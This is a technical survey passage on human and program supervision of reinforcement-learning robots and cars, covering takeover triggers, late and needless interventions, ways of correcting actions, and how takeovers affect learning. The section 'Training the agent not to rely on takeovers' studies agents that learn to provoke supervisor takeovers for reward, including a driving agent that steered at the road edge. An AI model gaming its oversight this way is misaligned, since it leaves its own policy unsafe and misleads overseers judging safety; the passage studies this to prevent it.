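In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, a robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. Removing either novelty or risk from the criteria for calling the human reduced this to 49. ThriftyDAgger needed fewer takeovers per attempt than HG-DAgger (0.88 against 1.49), but they lasted longer, and the human issued about twice as many commands. Ten volunteers then each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average while the volunteers played a memory game between calls. With HG-DAgger, they completed 5.1, although the volunteers did nothing but watch them. Robots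 sometimes had to wait for the human, which is usually possible for an arm above a bench but not for a car on a motorway.

### Disagreement and value

A program can also use a disagreement trigger, which hands control to the supervisor when the agent proposes an action the supervisor would be unlikely to take. Hoque and colleagues object that a large difference between their actions hardly matters while a gripper moves through empty space, but a small one can ruin a grasp.

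Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, set out a further objection and an alternative. In their experiments the supervisor is a trained program, the teacher, with policy $\pi_t$. Their disagreement trigger fires when the agent is too unlikely to choose the teacher's actions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_t(\cdot|s)}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right] < \varepsilon.$$

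Their value trigger fires only when the agent's action would lower the expected return by more than a tolerance:

$$V^{\pi_t}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot|s)}\left[Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)\right] > \varepsilon.$$

The first term is the return if the teacher drives from now on. The second is the return if the agent acts once and the teacher drives after that. Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry, and following it is worth 50 points. Pulling out to overtake is worth 49.5, and steering into the barrier is worth 10. If the teacher would always follow, a disagreement trigger blocks both manoeuvres. A value trigger with a tolerance of 1.2 blocks only steering into the barrier.

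Xue, Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with such a car. Its cautious teacher never overtakes, so under the disagreement trigger the teacher takes control whenever the agent tries to. The car never completes an overtake, so the agent has no experience of one to learn from. Under the value trigger, the agent learned to overtake. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ matters here because $Q^{\pi_t}$ is calculated as if the teacher takes over after a single action. If the teacher would then drop back behind the lorry, pulling out does not look better than following, and the agent may continue only because each step lowers the value by less than $\varepsilon$.

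The bounds on the executed policy show the same contrast. For any rule that switches between agent and teacher,

$$\left|J(\pi_{\text{exec}}) - J(\pi_t)\right| \le \frac{(1-\beta)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D.$$

Here $D$ is the average distance between the agent's and the teacher's action probabilities, $\beta$ is the share of that disagreement that falls in states where the teacher has control, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. A strict disagreement trigger makes the right-hand side small, so the executed policy can be neither much worse nor much better than the teacher.

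With the value trigger, each step the agent keeps costs at most $\varepsilon$, and steps under the teacher cost nothing. Adding up the discounted losses $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots$ gives

$$J(\pi_{\text{exec}}) \ge J(\pi_t) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

with no ceiling above. Xue, Peng and colleagues count the single factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ as an advantage, since at $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100 and its square is 10,000. The comparison is somewhat generous, because $\varepsilon$ is already in units of long-run return. With their setting of $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the guarantee permits a loss of 120 points in a simulator that awards 20 for reaching the destination.

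For safety, they subtract $\eta$ points of reward for each unit of harm. If $C$ is the expected discounted harm, the same argument gives

$$C(\pi_{\text{exec}}) \le C(\pi_t) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\eta(1-\gamma)} + \frac{J(\pi_{\text{exec}}) - J(\pi_t)}{\eta}.$$

Because of the last term, the bound allows more harm when the executed policy earns more reward. With $\eta = 10$, a policy that earns 20 points more than the teacher could cause two more crashes and still satisfy the bound. A value trigger therefore limits harm only as far as the reward penalizes it, whereas a disagreement trigger with a cautious supervisor still limits risk even if the reward is badly chosen.

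The experiments used a driving simulator with 100 training scenes and 50 unseen test scenes. The teacher first drove for 50,000 steps so that ten value networks could learn $Q^{\pi_t}$. At ten decisions a second, this would take a human 83 minutes. The teacher also took over when the ten networks' estimates varied too much, which suggests an unfamiliar situation. Xue, Peng and colleagues set both thresholds to keep takeovers below 5 per cent of steps. With good, middling and poor teachers, the agent's performance levelled off within 200,000 steps, and it outperformed the weaker teachers. Expert-guided policy optimisation, an earlier method with a disagreement trigger, stayed close to the weaker teachers' level. However, the earlier method did best at balancing a simulated pendulum, a task with a single control in which the teacher's action was never far from the best one.

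### A trigger that learns from human verdicts

A value trigger needs a reward function and a supervisor whose policy a program can query, and neither is available with a human driver. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (2025), Xue, An and Yan replace both with human judgements. They train a second program, the gating agent, whose only decision at each step is whether to call the human.

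They argue that simpler machine-gated triggers tend to miss danger or signal for a takeover when none is needed. In one of their driving examples, a trigger based on uncertainty did not react when the car was pointing the wrong way, because uncertainty can be low in dangerous places that the agent has visited a few times. A trigger trained to imitate human takeover decisions did react, but it also signaled for a takeover once the car was safe again, probably because people tend to be overcautious near danger.

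When the gating agent calls, the human does three things. They judge whether the call was justified, drive for a fixed number of steps (four in the main experiments), and say whether this stretch of driving went better than their previous one. A model turns these comparisons into a score for each state and action. The gating agent learns a value function $Q_g$ from the verdicts and scores together, and calls the human whenever

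$$Q_g(s, \text{call}) > Q_g(s, \text{don't call}).$$

The threshold thus comes from comparing two forecasts, so nobody has to set a number for it. One weakness is that the human gives verdicts only on the gating agent's calls. If the agent misses a danger, the human gives no verdict on it, and the danger can influence later decisions only through the learned score.

The agent never trains on the human's actions. It receives −1 for its last action before a takeover and 0 for every other action, and the takeover counts as the end of an episode in training. The agent therefore cannot learn clumsy driving from the human, though a clumsy human can leave the car in an awkward position when the agent resumes.

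Xue, An and Yan prove that the executed policy is at most $2\varepsilon_r/(1-\gamma)^2$ worse than the better of the human and the agent, where $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest error in the learned score. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 200 points, which is most of the 264 points their trained cars collected per trip. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments rather than from this bound.

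In tests on three simulated walking and hopping robots, programs of low, medium and high skill replaced the human. On a scale where an expert scores 100, the trained agents averaged 94, 118 and 87 on the three robots, while the best competing methods averaged 92, 83 and 60. The closest competitor on the first two robots was *RLIF* (2023), which also turns takeovers into penalties but lets the supervisor decide when to take over. The programs computed their judgments and preferences from the true reward, so their feedback was more reliable than a person's would be.

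The driving test used real people, students new to the simulator, and the experimenters added random delays to the controls. The students were involved in 7,900 of 20,000 training steps, while with *RLIF* they were involved throughout. The total safety cost during training, which counts collisions and departures from the road, was 51, against 63 with *RLIF*. Driving alone on new roads, the agent reached its destination on 40 per cent of trips, which is more than the 19 per cent with *RLIF* but far too few for unsupervised deployment. Its safety cost per trip was also higher, 5.8 against 3.9, perhaps partly because it got further.

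### Late takeovers and needless ones

A trigger can fail by firing too late or not at all, or by firing when the agent would have coped. Changing the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common. In a made-up example, a car approaches an obstacle 1,000 times at 15 m/s. On 900 approaches the agent brakes by itself, 30 to 60 metres from the obstacle. On the other 100 it does not brake. If the car has not begun to brake by a set distance from the obstacle, the supervisor takes over after a delay of 0.75 to 2.75 seconds. Including this delay, and with braking of 6 m/s², the car needs 30 to 60 metres to stop. If all distances in these ranges are equally likely, the results are as follows.

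| Distance at which the supervisor reacts | Takeovers too late to prevent a collision | Needless takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 100 | 0 |
| 36 m | 80 | 180 |
| 45 m | 50 | 450 |
| 54 m | 20 | 720 |
| 60 m | 0 | 900 |

The supervisor makes nine needless takeovers for each collision prevented. If the agent improves so that it fails to brake in only one of 1,000 approaches, that number rises to 999. A supervisor who finds that nearly every takeover was unnecessary may well start to wait longer before intervening, just when the remaining failures are hardest to anticipate.

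Needless takeovers also affect learning. Xue, Peng and colleagues show that the possible gap between the states visited in training and those the agent would visit alone grows with $\beta$. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) add in *RoG-DAgger* that early takeovers keep the agent out of the dangerous situations it most needs to learn about. They designed a trigger for a driving simulator in which a program acts as the expert. When the expert predicts a collision, a simulation tests whether full braking on the planned path would prevent it, in which case the agent keeps control. Otherwise, the simulation looks for another path or speed that would avoid the collision, and the expert takes over while one still exists.

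A more accurate forecast can reduce both errors. On recorded drives that ended in a collision, 82 per cent of this trigger's activations fell within the last two seconds before impact, and it fired in that window before 65 per cent of the collisions. For the best alternative, which assumes that nobody brakes or steers, the figures were 51 and 50 per cent. The new trigger also fired less than half as often as the alternative on drives without a collision. Two seconds is enough for a program that acts immediately, but a human with a 1.5-second delay, driving towards a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s, has to start reacting 2.75 seconds before the car would hit it.

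A threshold that suits an untrained agent will interrupt a competent one too often. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) changes the trigger during training on a real robot arm. A program chooses between the agent and two automatic helpers, and periodically makes the agent work without help to measure its skill. In one task, the agent's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent as its success rate rose from zero to 88 per cent. Across five tasks, humans controlled 0.77 per cent of the steps, compared with 54 per cent under a human-gated method. The 0.77 per cent excludes time spent watching, and a human could still override the system.

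### Why a late takeover blames the wrong action

*RLIF* and the gating method both penalise the agent's last action before a takeover. This works if the supervisor reacts instantly. But suppose an agent making ten decisions a second swerves towards a parked car and then starts to brake, and the supervisor takes the wheel 1.5 seconds after the swerve. Fifteen actions separate the mistake from the takeover, so the penalty falls on the braking. Xue, An and Yan expect reinforcement learning to pass the penalty back to the swerve, since the critic gradually learns that a swerve leads to a takeover. But until the agent has also braked many times without a takeover, the critic will undervalue braking too.

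*Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several actions before the takeover and penalizes earlier ones less because their contribution is less certain. Rewarding the outcome of the whole episode is riskier, because if the human rescues the car and the trip succeeds, the agent's swerve that led to the rescue is rewarded too. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) therefore credits the outcome only to the agent's actions after the human hands back control.

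In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured how delayed takeovers affect the agent's performance. They trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data from a programmed expert. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. When the expert takes over late, the agent sees how to escape a crisis but not how to avoid one. In driving experiments, human experts sometimes took over late because they failed to react in time, and sometimes because they waited to see whether the agent would recover.

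One approach is to ask the human afterwards how late each takeover was, on a scale from 1 (after a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent the crash). If a slow supervisor took over during one stretch of driving and an equally or more alert one let another stretch pass, the first was presumably worse. From many such comparisons, a program learns a cost for each action, so it does not have to treat every action before a takeover as bad. On a simulated highway, 34 per cent of runs ended in a collision or off the road, against 85 per cent with HG-DAgger. The figure rose to 58 per cent when the program used the delay the experimenters had requested instead of the one the human reported. At a busy junction the method made little difference, with 40 per cent of runs ending this way against 45.

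## Replacing or correcting the agent's action, and what this does to learning

When a trigger fires, a human or a program can replace the agent's command outright, move it to the nearest safe command, or blend it with a safe one. The choice affects how smoothly the machine moves and what the agent learns from steps when its command was changed.

### Three ways to change a steering command

Let $A(s)$ be the set of actions that keep the machine in the safe set from state $s$. Replacement is the switching rule for safe sets, under which the machine executes the agent's proposed action if it is in $A(s)$ and otherwise executes the backup policy's action, $a_{\text{exec}} = \pi_b(s)$.

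Projection picks the safe action closest to the proposal:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{\hat a \in A(s)} \lVert \hat a - a \rVert^2.$$

Blending takes a weighted average. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, write it as

$$a_{\text{exec}} = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,\pi_b(s), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

where the weight $\lambda$ depends on the state.

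As a made-up example, suppose a lorry is parked ahead on the right. Steering less than 3° to the left would clip it, and steering more than 10° to the left would put the car in the path of oncoming traffic. The backup policy steers 6° to the left. With positive angles to the left, the three methods give these results:

| Agent proposes | Replacement | Projection | Blend with $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
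| −5° | 6° | 3° | 0.5° |
| 1° | 6° | 3° | 3.5° |
| 4° | 4° | 4° | 5° |

Projection changes the command least, but it leaves the car at the edge of the safe range, where a small error in calculating that edge means a collision. Replacement leaves more room but can turn the wheel by 11° at once. The equal blend steers the car into the lorry in the first row and changes a safe command in the last. Raising −5° to 3° would require $\lambda$ to be at least 8/11, or about 0.73.

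Blending can also fail when both commands are safe. If an obstacle stands in the middle of a wide road, the agent may steer left around it while the backup steers right, and the average of the two commands steers straight into it. Projection has a related problem. If the agent proposes driving straight ahead, there may be two nearest safe commands, one on each side. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that the set of safe actions is convex, so it has no such gap and the nearest safe action is unique.

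### What a human can supply, and how control goes back

A human with a wheel or joystick can easily supply a replacement action. To project the agent's action onto the safe range, they would need to know the exact action and the exact edge of the range several times a second, so a program is better suited to projection. Blending happens physically if a driver and a steering motor pull on the same wheel, and the result depends on which pulls harder. A program could also set $\lambda$ and take the joystick's position as the safe command. But the blending formula needs a safe command whenever $\lambda$ is above zero, even when danger is still some way off, so the human would have to steer much of the time.

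A takeover usually lasts many steps, so the method needs a rule for ending it. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple one for legged robots. A program takes control when the robot's height and tilt leave a set region around its normal upright posture, and returns control when they re-enter it. On one robot, these recoveries lasted 159 steps on average, about eight seconds. Because the same boundary starts and ends a recovery, the agent can immediately leave the region again and trigger another recovery.

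Returning control from a human to the agent can also cause a sudden change in action. If the driver is holding the wheel at 6° and the agent commands −5°, the car will swerve when the driver lets go. ThriftyDAgger avoids this by waiting until the two commands nearly match. Another option is to blend the commands during the handover. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0 over ten steps would spread the 11° change into steps of 1.1°, provided that every intermediate command is safe and the driver stays ready until the end. Even a smooth handover has to wait until the car is well inside the safe set.

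### Changing an action early to avoid an abrupt stop

For a robot arm near a person, the replacement is often an emergency stop, which is safe but can be uncomfortable for people and hard on the hardware. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) trained a simulated arm with six joints to reach a target near a moving co-worker. They simulated the co-worker using recorded movements with random starting positions, and a program acted as supervisor. Several times during each of the agent's actions, the program checked whether the arm could continue for one more short interval and then stop without entering any space the person could have reached by then. If the check failed, the arm carried out the last stop that had passed.

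These failsafe interventions occurred in 2.5 per cent of the agent's steps, or 10 times in a full episode of 400 steps, and in as many as 7.5 per cent, or 30 times, early in training. Many actions passed the first check and then failed a later one, because each check covered only the next short interval. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff added a check before the action begins, which covers the whole action and a stop after it. If the action fails, the program either tries random alternatives until one passes or shortens the movement to the longest stretch that is clear of the person. If neither works, the program replaces the action with a neutral one, such as staying put.

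With either method, failsafe interventions fell to about 0.25 per cent of steps, or one per full episode. This figure excludes actions changed by the early check. Random alternatives did not reduce task performance, and shortening the movement reduced it only slightly. The early check will also reject some actions that would have finished without a stop, because it allows for how far a person could move during the longer interval, which can be further than they actually do. In simulated navigation tasks, random sampling often found no acceptable alternative, and the projection-based method worked better.

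### When different proposals have the same result

In the steering example, projection turns both −5° and 1° into 3°. The car does the same thing and receives the same reward, so the agent cannot learn from the outcome that 1° was almost right and −5° was badly wrong. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. If $b$ is the safe action to which an unsafe action $a$ is projected, then

$$Q(s,a) = Q(s,b).$$

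The critic's estimate should therefore be flat from −5° to 3°, which gives the actor no gradient in either direction. If the agent controls braking as well as steering, projection removes only the part of the gradient that points directly towards the safe set, so the agent can still learn which point along the edge of that set is best. Replacing the action with a fixed backup removes the gradient in every direction.

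Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to include projection in training. In the first, the safeguard is part of the environment. The critic rates the agent's proposals and has to discover from data that some of them lead to the same outcome. In the second, the safeguard is part of the policy. The critic rates only executed actions, and the program calculates how a change in the proposal would affect the value through the projection:

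$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a_{\text{exec}}}\cdot\frac{\partial a_{\text{exec}}}{\partial a}.$$

For any proposal below 3°, the executed angle stays at 3°, so the last factor is zero and the learning signal disappears.

The best achievable return is provably the same in both designs. The training updates are also identical for algorithms that sample actions from a learned distribution and whose critic rates only states. They differ for deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. In one design, a zero in the chain rule makes the actor's gradient exactly zero. In the other, the gradient comes from a learned critic, which is never perfectly flat, so the critic's errors can produce a nonzero gradient that changes the actor.

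Experiments by Markgraf and colleagues support this. They trained deterministic policies on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, managing a building's energy use and steering a point around obstacles. Without further changes, the two designs performed about equally on the pendulum, but the policy design did clearly worse on the other three tasks, and several of its runs failed to converge. With an added penalty that grew with the size of the correction, at least one version of the policy design matched or beat the penalised environment design on every task, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time. With a human supervisor, only the environment design is possible, because nobody can calculate the derivative of the person's response.

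Besides aliasing, the choice of safe action affects learning. In a benchmark on a simulated quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that replacement earned more reward than projection, averaged over five algorithms. Their replacement was a randomly chosen safe action, which gave the agent experience from the whole safe range, while projection kept returning it to the edge of that range. A human supervisor who responds to each danger in much the same way would give the agent less varied experience than random replacement does.

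### Why a rescue can teach the wrong lesson

Off-policy algorithms, such as the one in Kendall's car, can learn from a driver's commands. Many other algorithms, including the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), are on-policy, which means they assume that the current policy chose every action in the data. PPO makes an action more likely if the return afterwards was better than expected and less likely if it was worse.

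Suppose the policy draws steering angles from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each recorded action $a$ then pulls on the mean in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \mu} = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

With $\mu = -5°$ and $\sigma = 2°$, an action one standard deviation from the mean has a pull of 0.5 in one direction or the other. These pulls cancel on average if all actions turn out equally well. The driver's 6° has a pull of 2.75, which does not cancel because it is always in the same direction. If the rescue goes worse than the critic expected, the update moves the policy away from the driver's action and further towards the lorry.

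The standard correction multiplies each record by the ratio between the agent's and the supervisor's probabilities of choosing that action. This ratio can't be calculated if the supervisor is a deterministic controller, which has no probability density, or a human driver, whose probability density is unknown. Another option is to record the agent's proposed action instead of the supervisor's command. Markgraf and colleagues explain that this gives a correct gradient for the supervised system. However, an unsafe proposal is then credited with the return that follows the supervisor's correction, so the agent has no reason to stop making it.

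### A gradient for shared control

Daneshmand and colleagues solve the problem by leaving the supervisor's actions out of the part of the update that changes the agent's action probabilities. Let $M$ be the region in which the agent has control, $R$ the return of the whole episode, $\theta$ the parameters of the agent's policy, and $J_{\text{mix}}$ the expected return of the executed policy. They prove that

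$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R \sum_{t\,:\,s_t \in M} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices, the supervisor's choices and the machine's responses. Only the agent's choices depend on $\theta$, so the other factors drop out when we differentiate the log of this product. The formula therefore does not need the probabilities of the supervisor's actions, though those actions still affect learning through $R$.

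The proof requires that the state alone determines who has control, and that the supervisor's behaviour does not depend on the agent's parameters. A driver who watches only the car's position and speed roughly meets the first condition. The overseer in the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, who also judges the proposed action, does not. Human supervisors may well break the second condition by becoming more relaxed as the agent improves.

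SafeExplorer, the training method built on this result, also changes what the critic learns. It treats each unbroken run of takeover steps as a recovery segment, in which the agent earns no reward for the task. If a segment that starts in state $s_t$ lasts $k$ steps and succeeds, then

$$V(s_t) = \gamma^k\, V(s_{t+k}).$$

If the recovery ends in a fall, the value is the discounted reward of the final step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a successful recovery of 159 steps discounts the value of the state in which the agent resumes to a fifth. Long recoveries therefore lower the agent's return even without a separate penalty, as long as that value is positive. The formula is exact when the machine and the recovery controller are deterministic. If a human performed the recovery, each one would give only one noisy sample of the value. SafeExplorer also trains the agent to imitate the recovery controller's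 actions, but only those from successful segments.

Daneshmand and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, with ten training runs on each. A separately trained controller handled recoveries, and the region in which the agent had control grew during training. The table compares the method's average falls per run with those of ordinary PPO, which had no recovery controller. The last column includes falls during the recovery controller's own training.

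| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction with recovery training included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Unitree Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The figures in the last column are a fairer measure for someone who doesn't yet have a recovery controller. The larger figures are fair if the controller already exists or can be reused for many training runs.

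The gradient does not account for all of this improvement. On HalfCheetah, the new gradient with an ordinary critic earned the lowest reward of any variant. On Ant, the recovery controller often failed. Versions that did not restrict imitation to successful recoveries reached the target reward there in at most two of ten runs, while the full method reached it in all ten. With recovery switched off after training, the full method's Ant policy still earned 3,124 points, compared with 299 for PPO, though it fell 90 times during the evaluation.

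A version that recorded the agent's proposed actions during recoveries fell 51,987 times on Ant, more than PPO without any recovery. When the state alone decides who has control, a proposed action doesn't affect what follows, so its contributions to the gradient average out to zero. Noise and the agent's failure to learn how to avoid a failed recovery therefore seem more likely causes than the biased gradient that Daneshmand and colleagues blame for the problem with such records.

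The method does not guarantee that the robot won't fall, and it depends on a good recovery controller. On another simulated robot, inadequate recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO. The experiments used no human supervisors or real robots. Training on Ant would have taken about 111 hours of real time.

### Blending before the danger is close

Cao and colleagues argue that sudden switches between agent and backup disrupt learning, and they propose a gradual transition instead. Their system, AutoSafe, measures a safety margin $m$ that falls from 1 well inside the safe region to 0 at its boundary. The weight of the safe action is

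$$\lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-m)} - 1}{e^p - 1},$$

where the agent learns the sharpness $p$ along with its policy. At a margin of 0.3, $\lambda$ is 0.59 if $p = 1$ but only 0.22 if $p = 5$, so a larger $p$ leaves the agent in control for longer.

If the agent changes its proposed angle by one degree, the executed angle changes by $1-\lambda$ degrees, so different proposals still have different results until $\lambda$ reaches 1. Exploration noise shrinks by the same factor, which makes the agent less erratic as it approaches danger. With $\lambda = 0.59$, for example, a standard deviation of 2° falls to 0.82°. At the boundary, or when a check finds the proposed action unsafe, AutoSafe sets $\lambda$ to 1 and executes only the safe action. The safety guarantee comes from this replacement, which blending makes less frequent.

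One experiment shows how sudden switching can hold back learning. An agent had to balance a pole on a cart and move the cart to a target, while the backup always steered towards the centre of the track. When the target was 10 or 20 centimetres from the centre, interventions under sudden switching stopped declining after about 20,000 steps, and the critic's errors rose sharply. With blending, the agent gradually relied less on the backup.

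Across four simulated tasks with five runs each, AutoSafe had no safety violations. Its return was much higher than replacement's for a quadrotor flying to a target (741 against 18), and higher by a smaller margin for the cart and pole (478 against 385). For a walking robot, the difference was well within the variation between runs. For insulin control, replacement did slightly better (−124 against −131). Cao and colleagues also trained a real cart and pole safely in three runs, at 50 decisions a second.

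AutoSafe needs a safe policy and a safety margin that engineers derive from a model of the machine, and it needs further adaptation to handle moving obstacles. A fast program can supply a safe command at every step, but a human would have to steer continuously to do so. Blending a human's commands with the agent's therefore looks more useful for smoothing the start and end of a takeover than for replacing takeovers.

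## Training the agent not to rely on takeovers

A good supervisor usually improves the trip they interrupt, so an agent that is rewarded for the whole trip, including the stretch the supervisor drove, can learn to provoke takeovers. Its own policy then gets more dangerous during training, even though the executed policy, which includes the supervisor's actions, stays safe.

### When a rescue pays

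In a made-up example, an agent driving a car on a winding road can either try to follow the road or steer at the barrier, which makes the supervisor take over and drive the rest of the way. The agent earns 5 points for a trip it completes alone, because it drives slowly and weaves, and 10 points for a trip with a takeover. When it tries to follow the road, a mistake leads to a takeover on one trip in five, so it earns $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 10 = 6$ points on average. Steering at the barrier earns 10 points every time, so the agent learns to do that.

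A penalty $\lambda$ for each takeover changes the comparison. Following the road becomes the better choice when

$$0.8 \times 5 + 0.2\,(10-\lambda) > 10 - \lambda,$$

which holds for any $\lambda$ above 5. The threshold is the difference between what a trip earns with a takeover and without one, and it doesn't depend on how often the agent needs help by accident. If the agent improves until its own trips earn 9 points, a penalty just above 1 is enough.

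An agent can learn to provoke takeovers without intending to deceive the supervisor. The update makes an action more likely when high reward follows it, and high reward follows steering at the barrier because the supervisor takes over. Some methods also add a bonus for steps under human control, and *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) shows that an ordinary critic can propagate this bonus back to the actions that provoked the takeover.

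Whether the agent responds to the incentive to rely on takeovers depends on its learning algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses what common algorithms learn in the long run when a supervisor changes their actions. Some ignore the changes completely, while others learn to avoid, to varying degrees, changes that lower their reward. Algorithms of the second kind would presumably also seek out changes that raise it.

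### A limit on takeovers

The penalty an agent needs depends on its current skill, so Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, let a program adjust it during training. In their method, expert-guided policy optimisation, a teacher with policy $\pi_t$ watches the agent. When the agent proposes an action $a$, the program looks up how likely the teacher would be to choose it, and the car executes

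$$a_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \pi_t(a \mid s) \ge \eta,\\ \text{an action drawn from } \pi_t(\cdot \mid s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For real-valued commands, this likelihood is a probability density. Suppose the teacher's steering angle follows a normal distribution with mean 6° and standard deviation 2°, and $\eta$ is 0.05 per degree. Commands between 2.7° and 9.3° then reach the car, and any other command causes a takeover. A higher $\eta$ narrows this range, which makes training safer but leaves the agent less freedom to explore. The experiments used commands on a different scale, and performance declined as $\eta$ rose above 0.05.

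The agent's task is to maximise its reward while keeping takeovers within a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le C.$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 on every step that the teacher controls and 0 on every other step. The limit $C$ was 20, in episodes of up to 1,500 steps. This is a constrained Markov decision process in which the cost measures reliance on the teacher instead of harm. Besides the usual critic $Q$, the program trains a second critic $Q_C$, which estimates how many takeover steps will follow an action. It then trains the actor to favour actions with a high value of $Q - \lambda Q_C$.

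The multiplier $\lambda$ is now the price of a takeover step. The ordinary rule adds each new excess over the limit to the old price, which can cause the same cycles of violation and overcorrection as with limits on harm. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain these cycles in terms of control engineering. The ordinary rule is integral control, which responds only to the running total of past errors. They add a term proportional to the present error and a term for its rate of change, and Peng and colleagues adopt the idea. If $e_k$ is the excess in training iteration $k$, measured as a plain count of takeover steps minus $C$, the price is

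$$\lambda_k = K_p\,e_k + K_i \sum_{j \le k} e_j + K_d\,(e_k - e_{k-1}),$$

with $K_p = 5$, $K_i = 0.01$ and $K_d = 0.1$, and with zero as its lowest value. The next table applies these settings to an invented agent whose takeovers fall to the limit within three iterations. For comparison, it also shows an ordinary rule that adds five times each excess.

| Iteration | Takeover steps per episode | Excess over 20 | $\lambda$ under the ordinary rule | $\lambda$ with all three terms |
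|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 150 | 150.3 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 200 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

Under the ordinary rule, the penalty per takeover is still at its peak when takeovers have fallen to the limit, so the agent keeps giving up reward to avoid takeovers that the limit permits. With all three terms, the penalty falls as the excess shrinks. If the agent still gains reward by provoking takeovers when the penalty is zero, the excess returns and the running total slowly builds up a lasting penalty.

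### What the agent learned without the limit

The supervisor in the main experiments was a program that Peng and colleagues had trained at length with a constrained version of PPO and extra penalties for dangerous actions. They trained the agent in 100 scenes in a driving simulator and tested it without the supervisor in 50 new ones. They ran each experiment five times, with about 200,000 steps of training. The table gives the share of test trips that reached the destination and the average safety cost per trip, which rises by 1 with each collision.

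| Version | Success in tests | Safety cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| No limit on takeovers | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Trigger based on fixed rules | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary update of $\lambda$ | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| No task reward | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| The teacher itself | 0.86 | 1.26 |

Without the limit, takeovers became extremely frequent and the agent learned to drive straight at the edge of the road. In the tests, where no teacher could take over, it drove off the road every time. Someone who looked only at the safety of the executed policy during training could have missed this failure.

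The rule-based trigger called the teacher when the car came too close to another vehicle or to the edge of the road. It probably did poorly because it is hard to write rules for every danger. The agent did surprisingly well without any task reward, when only takeovers counted towards its score. But it could still learn from the teacher's driving, because the critic's training favoured the teacher's actions during takeovers.

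The method depends on a good teacher. The agent had more accidents in training and ended with a lower return when its teacher succeeded on only 60 or 30 per cent of test trips. Peng and colleagues suspect that a poor teacher takes over so erratically that the signal misleads the agent.

In a small additional trial, a person supervised the car on a single map and took over by pressing a paddle on the steering wheel. The agent reached 90 per cent success after 15,000 steps, while an unsupervised constrained baseline needed 185,000 steps to reach 94 per cent. The supervised agent's total safety cost during training was 6.14, compared with hundreds for the unsupervised baselines. In the final test, the constrained baseline had the lower safety cost per trip, at 0.06 against 0.12. The trial did not test the probability-based trigger, because the person decided when to take over, and results from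 one map do not establish how the agent would drive elsewhere.

Other methods penalise the agent only at the start of a takeover. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) does this on the grounds that the human's actions cause the states that follow. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a later driving method, does the same, with a penalty that depends on how far the agent's action differs from the human's. If the supervisor on the winding road drives for 50 steps, a penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to the same total as a single penalty of 5. But a per-step penalty also penalises the agent when a cautious supervisor keeps control longer than necessary, while a single penalty doesn't distinguish a long rescue from a short one.

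### Learning only from the moment of a takeover

*RLIF* drops the task reward. The agent receives −1 for the action just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. An off-policy algorithm learns from all the data, including the steps that the human drove. The argument is that people can often detect a mistake more easily than they can correct it well. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision has recognised the danger. An agent that copies the braking learns only to stop at the last moment, whereas one that learns to avoid the takeover has to stay out of that situation.

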